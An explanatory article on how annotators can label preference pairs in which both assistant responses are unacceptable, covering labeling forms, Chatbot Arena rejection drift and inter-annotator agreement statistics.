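# Labeling pairs in which both assistant responses are unacceptable

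## What does it mean for both responses to be unacceptable?

Companies that build AI assistants train their language models partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. The prompt, the responses and the label together make up a preference pair. In a both-bad pair, neither response meets the standard for an acceptable answer, but the annotator still has to record something.

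Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. The correct answer is 2 h 35 min. Response A counts two hours to 16:35, 25 minutes to 17:00 and 10 more to 17:10, but adds these up incorrectly and gives 2 h 45 min. Response B gives 3 h 25 min with no working. (Subtracting the hours and then taking the smaller number of minutes from the larger, a common schoolroom error, gives the same figure.) Almost anyone would call Response A better, since it is off by 10 minutes and Response B by 50, but neither is acceptable for a user who has a connection to catch.

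### How people collect preference pairs, and what the pairs are for

Developers usually buy comparisons from firms that employ annotators. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of over 40,000 pairs from the chipmaker Nvidia, built from prompts that users had typed into chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five annotators compared the answers. Other comparisons come from the public. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes before learning which models wrote them.

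Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than write good ones partly because many requests, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer to check against. Comparing also takes less effort. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on training with human feedback, Lambert observes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Annotators often grade the strength of their preference too ("slightly better", "much better"), but Lambert says almost everyone reduces those grades to a two-way label before training, which makes one response the chosen response and the other the rejected response.

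Before training on preference pairs, a developer normally runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate responses that the developer supplies. These responses must be good enough to copy, and SFT does not use rejected responses.

A reward model is the commonest product of preference pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which then stands in for a human judge when the developer trains the assistant or picks among its outputs. To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

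P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices likely. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predictions, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

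Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model after training. The assistant generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This procedure doesn't check whether that response is good. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that on a hard prompt it may return the least bad of many poor options.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses.

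### The relative choice and the absolute verdict

An annotator who judges that A is better than B is making a relative choice and needs only the two responses. Judging that A is fit to send is an absolute verdict, for which the annotator doesn't need a second response but does need a standard to hold A against.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models a Chatbot Arena voter who perceives a quality q(A) in one response and q(B) in the other, and accepts a response only if its quality reaches a threshold t. Response A is better when q(A) > q(B). Both are bad when max(q(A), q(B)) < t, that is, when even the better response falls short of the threshold. Because the comparison doesn't involve t, raising the threshold can make both responses unacceptable without changing which one is better.

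Two responses, each acceptable or not, allow four combinations. Suppose the standard for the train question is that the stated duration must be correct:

| State of the pair | Response A | Response B | A careful annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 2 h 35 min, with clear working | 2 h 35 min, no working | A is better |
| Only A acceptable | 2 h 35 min, with clear working | 3 h 25 min, no working | A is better |
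| Only B acceptable | 2 h 45 min, with sensible working | 2 h 35 min, no working | B is better |
| Neither acceptable | 2 h 45 min, with sensible working | 3 h 25 min, no working | A is better |

Three of the four rows carry the same label, "A is better", so an engineer who receives only that label cannot tell whether A is an excellent answer or just the less bad of two wrong ones. An annotator who skims, likes the tidy working and never checks the sum will give the remaining row that label too, so with careless annotators the label alone doesn't rule out any of the four cases.

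Rho and Lee complain that the field often treats the chosen response as "desirable" when it is only known to have beaten one alternative. Lambert likewise writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen answer is frequently not correct in any global sense and that every available response to a prompt may be wrong. He adds that models can still learn from such comparisons if the labels are good. Whether this is true matters a good deal, but he offers it as an observation, not an experimental result.

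### Ties, pairs the annotator cannot judge, and broken prompts

Several other situations look like a both-bad pair in a spreadsheet and call for different treatment.

A tie means that neither response is better than the other. Two responses that give the correct answer of 2 h 35 min equally clearly are tied. Two responses that both give the wrong answer of 3 h 25 min are also tied, but both are bad. In the original train pair, both responses are bad but they aren't tied, because A is clearly closer. So neither condition implies the other. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", and the "both are bad" button gets roughly one vote in six.

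Analysts lose this distinction when they count both kinds of draw as one outcome. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked what a draw between two models indicates. They found that how close the models were in the rankings made almost no difference to how often they drew. They also had a language model rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found draws 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They interpret this to mean that easy questions let both models succeed, which is the opposite of a both-bad pair. But because they count all draws together, their data may also include draws in which both models failed, and the study can't show how many there are of each kind.

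The Nvidia guidelines also blur the distinction between a tied pair and one in which both responses are unacceptable. They have no option for a tie (an annotator who finds the responses equal should slightly prefer the shorter one), but they do include the option "Neither response is valid". An annotator who picks it must begin the written justification by stating that the two responses are equally unhelpful, which would be false of the train pair.

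A pair that the annotator cannot judge is different from a pair in which both responses are unacceptable. If both responses to the train question are in Polish and the annotator reads no Polish, the responses may still be perfect. Wang and colleagues have annotators flag and skip tasks like this, including those that need fluency in another language, those that need programming knowledge when the annotator was not hired for it, and those that depend on events after July 2024. The flag means that the task doesn't suit the annotator. If the annotator marks "neither" instead, the data will contain a false verdict on two responses that could be excellent.

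A prompt that makes no sense can still have an acceptable response. Suppose the user gives a train's departure time, forgets the arrival time, and asks how long the journey takes. No one can work out the duration, but a response can ask when the train arrives. If both responses invent an arrival time, the pair is both bad, and the problem is in the responses rather than the prompt. Nvidia's annotators likewise still rate the response when a conversation opens with nonsense, based on how well it handles the prompt. When a question rests on a false premise, they should generally prefer the response that points this out. They skip requests that the models had no means of fulfilling, such as a summary of a web page that the model cannot open.

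### The ways to fail, and who sets the standard

Responses can be unacceptable for very different reasons. Both original answers to the train question are wrong. If the user had asked for the journey time in minutes only, "2 h 35 min" would be correct but would not follow the instruction. A response that gave 2 h 35 min after four paragraphs on the history of railway timetables would be correct and responsive but tiresome to read, so it would be merely weak. A response could be unsafe if the user instead asked how to climb aboard the train while it is moving. Accuracy would not make that response acceptable, because a correct method may do more harm than an incorrect one.

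These differences affect what a dataset can show. Nvidia's annotators tick separate boxes for incorrect information, missing key information, missed requirements and unwarranted refusals. But the dataset contains almost no unsafe material, because Wang and colleagues filtered it out beforehand and had annotators skip any that remained. Findings about their "neither" label therefore apply to unhelpful answers and hardly at all to unsafe ones.

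Research on poor responses also discusses responses that are low-scoring or that come from a weaker model than the one in training, but a response can be either of these and still be acceptable. Low-scoring means that a reward model gave the response a low score, which can happen to a correct but curt answer. A weaker model can also give a good answer, since even a small, old model can work out the time between 14:35 and 17:10.

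Whether a response is acceptable also depends on the standard applied, and the Nvidia guidelines set a low one. An annotator should choose "neither" only for egregious failures, when both responses earn 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. If both follow the prompt without a critical error, the annotator must pick a winner, even if both could be much better. In one worked example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong, while the second gets the date and city right but names England. The guidelines rank the first response higher because the user asked about the winner, though an encyclopedia editor would reject both for their factual errors.

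Conscientious annotators could disagree about the train pair even when they follow the same written guidelines. Annotators should choose "neither" under one guideline when neither response provides a correct answer, and that is true of this pair. But another guideline requires both responses to rate 2 or lower, and Response A could plausibly earn a 3, the rating for a response that is partially helpful but misses the goal in some way, because its method is sound and it makes only one mistake.

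The standard also depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee expect annotators to reject far more readily on a factual question that demands precision than on a creative request where small errors hardly matter. Chatbot Arena has no written standard, and Chen and colleagues model each voter as having a private threshold. The standard can also depend on what the response is for. A mathematics teacher who wants a worked solution with one mistake for pupils to find would be happy with Response A.

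For an ordinary assistant, however, both responses in the train pair are unacceptable, and the developer has to choose whether to discard the pair, keep the label "A is better", or pay for a correct response. Discarding the pair keeps the wrong answer, 2 h 45 min, out of the training data but loses the true information that A's method is better than B's guess. Keeping the label preserves that information but makes a wrong answer the "chosen" response. A written-out correct calculation could be used for SFT or as the chosen response in a new pair, but writing takes more skill and time than judging, and the cost grows with every pair.

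## What can annotators be asked to record about such a pair?

A developer can discard, keep or rewrite both-bad pairs only if the labels identify them. Many labeling forms don't let annotators mark such pairs, and some that do fail to record which response is better. For the train pair, a full record would show that Response A (2 h 45 min) is better than Response B (3 h 25 min) and that neither is acceptable.

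Counting the states a pair can be in helps us compare forms. If we ignore ties and assume that an annotator never prefers an unacceptable response to an acceptable one, there are six states. Either response can be better, and in each case both responses, only the better one, or neither can be acceptable. The train pair is in the state "A is better, neither is acceptable", and a good form would let an engineer work that out from the label alone.

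### From a forced choice to a two-step form

In a forced choice, the annotator must pick A or B. The label for the train pair, "A is better", fits three of the six states. Developers accept this partly because they worry that annotators would use other options to avoid difficult choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Nvidia dataset that omitted the option to call two responses equally good, in order to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look closely at small differences.

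Grades of preference strength recover a little of the lost information. Annotators for both Nvidia datasets choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The 2025 guidelines from Wang and colleagues allow "much better" only when the responses differ by at least two points on the five-point helpfulness scale. The lowest score is 1, so a response rated "much better" must have scored at least 3, which rules out pairs where both responses scored 1 or 2. A grade of "better" doesn't rule them out. The guidelines prescribe it when the winner is misleading or ignores some instructions and the loser is completely wrong, which describes the train pair fairly well. Reducing the grades to a two-way label before training discards this information.

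Annotators can be given a "both bad" button to press instead of choosing a response. An annotator who presses it for the train pair tells the developer that neither answer is acceptable, but not that A came closer. The button also changes what the other labels mean. If annotators press it whenever it applies, "A is better" implies that A is acceptable, which a forced choice never does. If they use it only for egregious failures, as Nvidia's guidelines require, the preferred answer may still be bad.

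Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used a careful version of this format. They built Arabic and English training data around a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Three senior scholars then compared answers from the resulting models, choosing "A is Better", "B is Better", "Tie" or "Both Fail". A tie required comparably high quality, and the instructions ruled it out for two poor responses. "Both Fail" required substantive deficiencies, meaning that neither response adequately addressed the request or that both contained significant errors or fundamental misunderstandings. An invented quotation or citation counted as a critical error, and "Both Fail" was appropriate if both responses contained one. Under these definitions, two responses that both give 3 h 25 min can't be labeled a tie. But "Both Fail" doesn't record which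 response failed less badly.

Annotators can also rate each response separately. While collecting their training data, Sencar and colleagues had experts label every response great, acceptable or unacceptable. Both train responses would be "unacceptable", so the labels again wouldn't record which is better. A finer scale records the order only if the responses get different scores. For example, if the pass mark is 3 out of 5 and A gets 2 and B gets 1, the scores show that A is better and that both failed.

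Nvidia's annotators therefore do both. They score each response on five scales, including correctness, clarity and helpfulness, and then state a preference. For the 2025 dataset they also write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, without mentioning the other one, and 10 to 50 words on the preference. With two scores, a pass mark and a preference, an engineer can distinguish all six states. But "Neither response is valid" replaces the preference, so an annotator who chooses it for the train pair leaves only the scores to show that A was better. (The 2025 team removes such pairs before training anyway.)

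On a two-step form, the annotator first chooses the better response and then says whether it is acceptable. For the train pair, the answers are "A" and "no". The annotator doesn't need to rate Response B, because if the better response is unacceptable, the worse one is too. If the better response is acceptable, though, the form doesn't record whether the other one is too.

This inference depends on annotators using the same standard in both steps. If they choose the more helpful response and then judge whether it is safe, they could reject it even though the less helpful response was acceptable.

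| Format | Label for the train pair | Which response is better | That neither is acceptable | States an engineer can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A is better | Kept | Lost | 2 of 6 |
| "Both bad" button in place of the choice | Both bad | Lost | Kept | 3 of 6 |
| Separate verdicts, no preference | A unacceptable, B unacceptable | Lost | Kept | 4 of 6 |
| Two-step form | A is better, A unacceptable | Kept | Kept | 4 of 6 |
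| Separate verdicts and a preference | A is better, A unacceptable, B unacceptable | Kept | Kept | 6 of 6 |

The last column counts distinct labels, some of which cover two states. Separate verdicts and the two-step form both produce four labels. Separate verdicts don't show which response is better when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable. The two-step form always shows which is better, but not whether the worse response is also acceptable when the better one is. For pairs in which both responses are unacceptable, the two-step form records as much as the fullest format, with one fewer question.

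### A label that merges "both bad" with "cannot judge"

Some forms have a "both bad" label that also covers other cases. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist misleading hints in a question, and scored the answers automatically. To check the scoring, they showed annotators the question, the correct answer and two anonymous responses, and asked them to choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label applies when both responses are wrong or malformed, or when nobody can judge the item reliably.

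A developer can't tell from this label whether a question still needs a correct answer, as the train question does, or is ambiguous and needs rewording.

The merged label also makes the statistics hard to interpret. Annotators chose it in 8.3% of 1,500 comparisons, so the share in which both responses were bad could be anything from zero to 8.3%. That figure averages over two tasks. Annotators chose the label for 11.2% to 14.4% of pairs when they compared single responses, but never when they compared groups of answers to several versions of the same question. The latter is unsurprising, because a model that gets one version right has not failed completely.

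Combining "both bad" and "cannot judge" in one label did little harm in Sun and colleagues' study. They wanted to know whether people and the automatic scorer would rank the models in the same order, and they counted both "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side. This may be tolerable in a ranking but wouldn't be in a training set, because it treats a shared failure like a shared success.

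Separate labels don't help if a team reports them together. In the 2024 Nvidia dataset, under 10% of samples had fewer than three usable annotations. Wang and colleagues explain that annotators had either skipped those tasks or called both responses invalid, but they don't say how often each happened.

### How much a preference adds to separate scores

Annotators can record a preference between the two responses as well as a score for each, and the preference can show differences that the scores miss. In Nvidia's 2024 data, each pair has two helpfulness scores and a preference, which mostly follows the difference between the scores (the correlation is 0.90). But among pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that a comparison can separate responses more finely than a five-point scale.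 They also found that preferences converted from scores were comparatively weak for training Bradley–Terry reward models. They suspect that annotators approach a response with different expectations when they rate it individually.

The 45.5% figure covers pairs of every quality, so two excellent answers that both scored 5 count as much as two hopeless ones that both scored 1. The team also excluded every annotation that marked both responses invalid, so the worst pairs are the most likely to be missing. The result makes it plausible that annotators can rank two bad responses with the same score, but it doesn't test this.

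Some of the agreement may also be chance, so a consistent preference in this dataset doesn't always mean that annotators saw a real difference. Three to five annotators judged each pair, none of them could declare a tie, and the team averaged the three annotations closest to one another. If annotators saw no difference and tossed a coin between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better", three annotators would all land on the same side a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always land on the same side, so the pair would always show a "consistent" preference.

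### The same problem in consumer research

Market researchers faced a similar problem before anyone was labeling chatbot responses. In a choice experiment, people see several products and pick one. A realistic experiment lets them refuse every product, as shoppers can, but a refusal doesn't reveal which product came closest. Brazell and colleagues (2006), in *The No-Choice Option and Dual Response Choice Designs*, examined designs that split the question in two, as the two-step form does for responses. People first choose among the products and then say whether they would really buy.

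Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, found that the option to choose nothing competes most directly with the options people tend to pick when they are unsure. When it was available, an option that was average on every attribute lost share relative to the others, and so did compromise options that sat between two extremes. Forcing a choice therefore doesn't spread the people who would have chosen nothing evenly over the other options.

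Annotators differ from shoppers in that they spend no money, usually judge on someone else's behalf, and see only two responses, so there can be no compromise option in the middle. But they probably also choose "both bad" when they are unsure. If so, A's win rate over B among the remaining pairs could differ from its win rate under a forced choice, even with the same annotators and responses. Win rates from forms with and without a "both bad" button may therefore not be comparable. A two-step form avoids this problem because annotators compare the responses in every pair, provided that knowing about the second question doesn't change how they answer the first.

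### What the guideline has to settle

Whichever format a developer picks, the guideline has to define how bad a response must be to count as unacceptable. Nvidia ties its "neither" option to helpfulness scores, but those scores need interpreting too. A response that scores 2 "mostly does not capture what the user was looking for" but is still usable and helpful in a small way, so two slightly usable responses can count as invalid.

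Words such as "adequately" and "significant" leave even more to the annotator's judgment. The three scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues read the same instructions and judged the same 150 comparisons between two of the models. One chose "Both Fail" in 32.0% of them, and the others in 6.0% and 5.3%. All three had led the teams that developed the framework, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. A dataset labeled by the strictest scholar would contain about six times as many both-bad pairs as one labeled by the most lenient. A guideline can leave less to the annotator's judgment by giving examples of responses that barely pass and responses that barely fail.

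The developer must also decide whether the standard comes from the user's need or from a fixed rubric. Sun and colleagues gave annotators the correct answer, so 2 h 45 min would fail no matter who had asked. Nvidia defines helpfulness by what the user was looking for, so Response A might be good enough for someone deciding whether to pack a lunch. Sencar and colleagues combine the two approaches, with criteria that begin with factual correctness and end with whether the response would help a user with this question. A fixed rubric makes verdicts easier to compare across annotators. A standard based on need is closer to an assistant's purpose, but the need often isn't clear from the prompt, and two annotators who guess differently will disagree about the same response without either making a mistake.

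The order of the questions could also matter. Nvidia's annotators score the responses before they rank them, while a two-step form begins with the comparison. An answer of 2 h 45 min looks nearly right next to 3 h 25 min, and an annotator who has just picked it as the better response may hesitate to fail it. Scoring each response first, with a written explanation that can't mention the other one, offers some protection against this. But an annotator who has already failed both responses may see little point in comparing them carefully. A developer who is unsure which effect is larger can give each order to half of the annotators and see whether the verdicts differ.

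Finally, annotators may use "both bad" to avoid hard comparisons, such as deciding which of two long, faulty proofs is less faulty, which can take an hour. Nvidia's process removes most of this temptation, because an annotator who chooses "Neither response is valid" must still score both responses and explain each helpfulness score in writing. A separate "cannot judge" option, with a required reason, also helps annotators who lack the expertise to compare the responses.

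How often an annotator chooses "Both Fail" doesn't show whether they have high standards or are reluctant to choose. The scholar who chose it in 32.0% of comparisons also chose "Tie" more often than the other two did, and picked a winner in only about 43% of cases, against 72% and 83% for the others. Either explanation could fit those rates. On a two-step form, annotators compare the responses before judging whether the better one is acceptable, so calling it unacceptable saves no work. A tired annotator can still pick A or B at random. The first step also needs a tie option, because without one, even a careful annotator could only pick at random when both responses give 3 h 25 min with no working.

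## How stable is the verdict that both responses are bad?

The three scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues read the same instructions but rejected both responses at very different rates. A single annotator can also change over time, which matters to a developer who collects labels all year and needs "both bad" to keep the same meaning. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change in Chatbot Arena votes. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters rejected both responses more and more often, even when the models stayed the same. Their choices of the better response changed much less and showed no trend in 2024.

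### Votes on models that did not change

The public log for this period holds 1,795,852 votes, and 17.0% of them are "both are bad". The monthly share began at 19.4% in May 2023 and ended at 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models improved a great deal. A typical model from the last month would score about 78% against a typical model from the first, counting a tie as half a win. If voters had kept the same standard and asked similar questions, they should have rejected far fewer responses.

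To separate the voters from the models, Chen and colleagues kept only votes between two models whose versions were fixed. Some were dated versions that a vendor publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. (A pair here means two models, which answer a new prompt each time, so the responses themselves differ from vote to vote.)

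In the threshold model, the share of rejections for two unchanging models can rise for only three reasons. Voters may raise t, the quality that the better response has to reach. They may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. Or the responses may get worse because of something other than the voter, such as harder prompts, a change in how a company runs the model, or a change to the website. The first two are changes in the voter, and we can't tell them apart from a vote. A voter who starts rejecting 2 h 45 min for the train journey may have become less tolerant of small errors, or may have started checking the arithmetic.

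Chen and colleagues estimated the trend with a simple equation:

P(both bad) = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own constant α, which accounts for how good the two models are. Voters might reject both responses 30% of the time for two weak models and 10% of the time for two strong ones, but this difference doesn't affect β, which depends only on how the votes on each pair of models change over time.

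They found that rejections rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (β, standard error 0.18). A simpler count also shows a rise. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and rejections rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Few pairs stayed on the site that long, though. 92% of all votes came in 2024, and a typical vote belongs to a pair that the site showed for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short ones. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

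### The choice of the better response

If voters reject both responses more often, some other kind of vote must become rarer:

| Vote on a fixed pair of models | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One response is better | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
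| Stronger model wins, when one response is better | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed level. Among votes for a winner, the stronger model (the one with the higher rating over the whole period) won about two-thirds of the time. Its share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months of 2023, when there were few votes and few models, but was roughly flat from December 2023. Over the 2024 data, the change in its share has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

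This result doesn't follow from the threshold model. A higher threshold removes some comparisons from the votes with a winner, and if the stronger model had won those comparisons more or less often than usual, its share of the remaining votes would have changed.

Arena voters who click "both are bad" don't pick a winner, so the flat line comes only from votes in which people were willing to name one. This result makes it more plausible that the choice between two bad responses is stable, but doesn't test whether it is.

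Individuals can also change their minds while the average stays flat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Absolute scores can vary too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who scored the same neutral response to a question about Kanye West at 87 one time and 54 another. Such changes largely average out over many labels if they don't favor one direction. The rise on Arena doesn't average out, because voters shifted in the same direction.

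### Harder prompts, changed settings and a changed website

Rejections rose even after Chen and colleagues tried to account for the possibility that voters asked harder questions in 2024. The log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven other tags, such as complexity and domain knowledge. When the researchers held the language, the code and mathematics labels and the seven tags constant, rejections rose by 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up turns, rejections rose by 1.30 points a month.

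One language model assigned the seven tags to every prompt by the same criteria, so the early and late tags are comparable. Comparisons over time are less reliable when the classifier changes. For example, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports substantially more hard prompts and coding in votes from April to July 2025 than before. But the site had also switched to a new classifier, which caught about 60% of the hard prompts in a test set where the old one caught 49%, so some of the increase may come from the new classifier.

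The tags can't capture everything about a prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate that unobserved differences would have to bias the result 36 times as strongly as the observed ones to explain the whole rise. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes they assume prompts could explain, and it drops to 2.7 under the loosest assumption they tabulate. The best check would be to compare votes on identical prompts at different dates. On prompts that the log flags as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true rise could be zero.

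A company can also alter a fixed model's behavior by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Such changes usually affect how much the model writes. Rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month among models whose answer length stayed stable, and by 2.12 points a month among pairs of open-weight models.

New layouts of the voting page do not seem to have caused the rise in rejections. Programmers changed the page's code 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. At the eleven major changes, the rejection rate moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as at comparison dates with no major change nearby, and it kept rising between changes.

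Chen and colleagues ran 28 versions of the analysis, and the estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. All are positive, and all but the one for recurring prompts are statistically significant. The evidence for a rise is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

### The same voters became harsher

A public website also attracts different people over time. If enthusiasts came first and sceptics later, rejections would rise even though no individual had changed. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections of fixed pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among the voters who had judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error.

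Newcomers became harsher as well. In first recorded votes, people were 1.25 points more likely to reject both responses for each month later that they arrived. They had no earlier votes on record, so they probably brought a higher standard with them, perhaps from using better assistants elsewhere. A single encounter with a strong model doesn't seem to be enough to raise someone's standard, since voters were no harsher than usual right after one.

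The log can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't record what other AI systems people had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. The "same voter" is also an approximation, because the log identifies voters by network address. A family or an office may share one address, and one person may vote from several.

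The study is a preprint, and its voters were public volunteers with no written standard. Trained annotators have guidelines, which may keep the threshold steadier. In *REPA* (2025), a dataset of Russian chatbot responses, annotators check each response for listed types of error, and a single error counts as poor performance. This rule leaves little room for the threshold to move, but annotators can still get better at spotting errors. A professional team therefore has good reason to check for drift, though its rate could be far from 1.71 points a month.

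### Removing the drift with fixed references

If all fixed models receive harsher verdicts at about the same rate, the votes on some of them can reveal how much the standard has moved, and the rest can be corrected. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they took three steps:

1. They set aside every pair that included the model and used the remaining fixed pairs to estimate how far rejections in each month lay above or below a baseline. This is the month effect.
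2. They subtracted the month effect from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
3. They estimated the trend that was left.

The first step leaves out the model's own pairs because including them would partly subtract the model's change from itself. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

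The correction removes whatever the models have in common in a given month. Its success shows that the rise didn't come from separate problems with individual models, and that a platform can correct for the rise without knowing its cause. It doesn't prove that the judges changed, because the correction would also remove a general shift toward harder prompts.

A labeling team can hold the task fixed too, by saving a set of prompts with their two responses and mixing them, unmarked, into each month's work. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 20% of these reference pairs in January and in 26% in June. The month effect for June is 6 points. If they also reject both responses in 30% of June's new pairs, that is about 24% by January's standard. A manager who saw the rate for new pairs rise from 25% in January to 30% in June might conclude that the assistant had become worse, when it had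 stayed about the same.

The reference set has to be fairly large. With 100 pairs, each judged once a month, the standard error of that 6-point difference is also about 6 points if we treat the two months as separate samples. With 1,000 pairs, it is about 2 points. Using the same pairs both times usually reduces the error somewhat. Annotators may also remember a pair and repeat their old verdict, which would hide the drift, so a team should show each annotator different reference pairs each month. The correct answers must also stay the same over time, so the set could include the train question but not a question about the current prime minister.

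The reference pairs should also resemble the new ones. In the threshold model, a slightly higher t changes the verdict only on pairs whose better response was barely acceptable. A reference set full of excellent and hopeless responses would show almost no drift, even if annotators had become much stricter about borderline cases. On Arena, the rise was similar for the weakest third of model pairs (1.63 points a month) and the strongest third (1.75), which suggests that the reference pairs don't have to match the new ones perfectly.

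Subtracting a month effect corrects the overall rate, but not individual labels. In the example, about 60 more of every 1,000 new pairs fail in June than would have failed in January, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. A team that uses the verdicts to filter pairs, or to train a model to recognize acceptable responses, would have to relabel borderline pairs under one standard. At a minimum, it should store the date with every verdict.

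Some teams may not want to remove the drift. If users now expect more, a verdict by January's standard shows whether a response would have satisfied them in January. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the current figure and the figure under a fixed standard. They also suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability, which the two-step form partly does.

### Do annotators agree on which responses are acceptable?

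Even with no drift, a verdict is of limited use if another annotator would have given the opposite one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a test of whether an assistant sets aside a remembered preference when it should. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Two annotators read 400 such situations, each with four candidate replies, and selected every reply they found acceptable. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, and both found none in 20 of those.

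These counts can support very different impressions. The annotators agreed in 374 of the 400 situations, or 93.5%, on whether there was any acceptable reply. But of the 46 situations in which either annotator rejected everything, the other agreed in only 20, or 43%. The first figure is high mainly because both annotators usually found something acceptable. (A developer who discards a case whenever one annotator rejects everything would lose 46 situations instead of 20.)

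Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the verdict that no reply is acceptable, the counts imply a chance agreement of about 85% and a κ of about 0.57. Annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a κ near zero. In the same study, they agreed on 97.75% of judgments about whether the user's request was natural and answerable, but one objected to three requests and the other to six, with no overlap, so κ was −0.01.

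The annotators agreed 87.72% of the time on whether a single reply was acceptable (κ = 0.728). They selected exactly the same acceptable replies out of four in only 62.0% of situations, roughly what four independent judgments with 87.72% agreement would produce. The study can't show how often both responses in an ordinary preference pair are bad, because four replies are less likely to all fail than two, and Lu and colleagues deliberately included a reply to an unrelated request among the four.

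### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, compared relative and absolute labels. They had language models answer worries about vaccines in a way that appealed to an opinion the reader already held. One group of annotators compared two messages and chose A, B or "Equal". Another group scored single messages from 1 to 5 on how well they fit the reader's opinion. Annotators agreed on 57.3% of the relative labels and 44.2% of the absolute ones.

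The same agreement rate can mean different things on forms with different numbers of options, because two annotators who pick at random agree half the time with two options, a third of the time with three and a fifth of the time with five. Relative labels appear more reliable at first, but raw agreement rates alone can't establish that they are.

The comparison between absolute and relative labels also depends on how Stureborg and colleagues counted agreement on the scores, which they don't spell out. If 44.2% is the rate of exact matches on the five-point scale, and annotators used all five scores equally often, chance agreement is 20% and κ is 0.30. For the relative labels, with 8.5% ties and the rest split evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 43% and κ is slightly lower, at 0.26. But the researchers may have first turned each pair of scores into A, B or "Equal", which fits their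 description better because they report that 19.5% of pairs were tied on score. In that case, chance agreement for the absolute labels is 36% and κ is only 0.13, half the figure for the relative labels.

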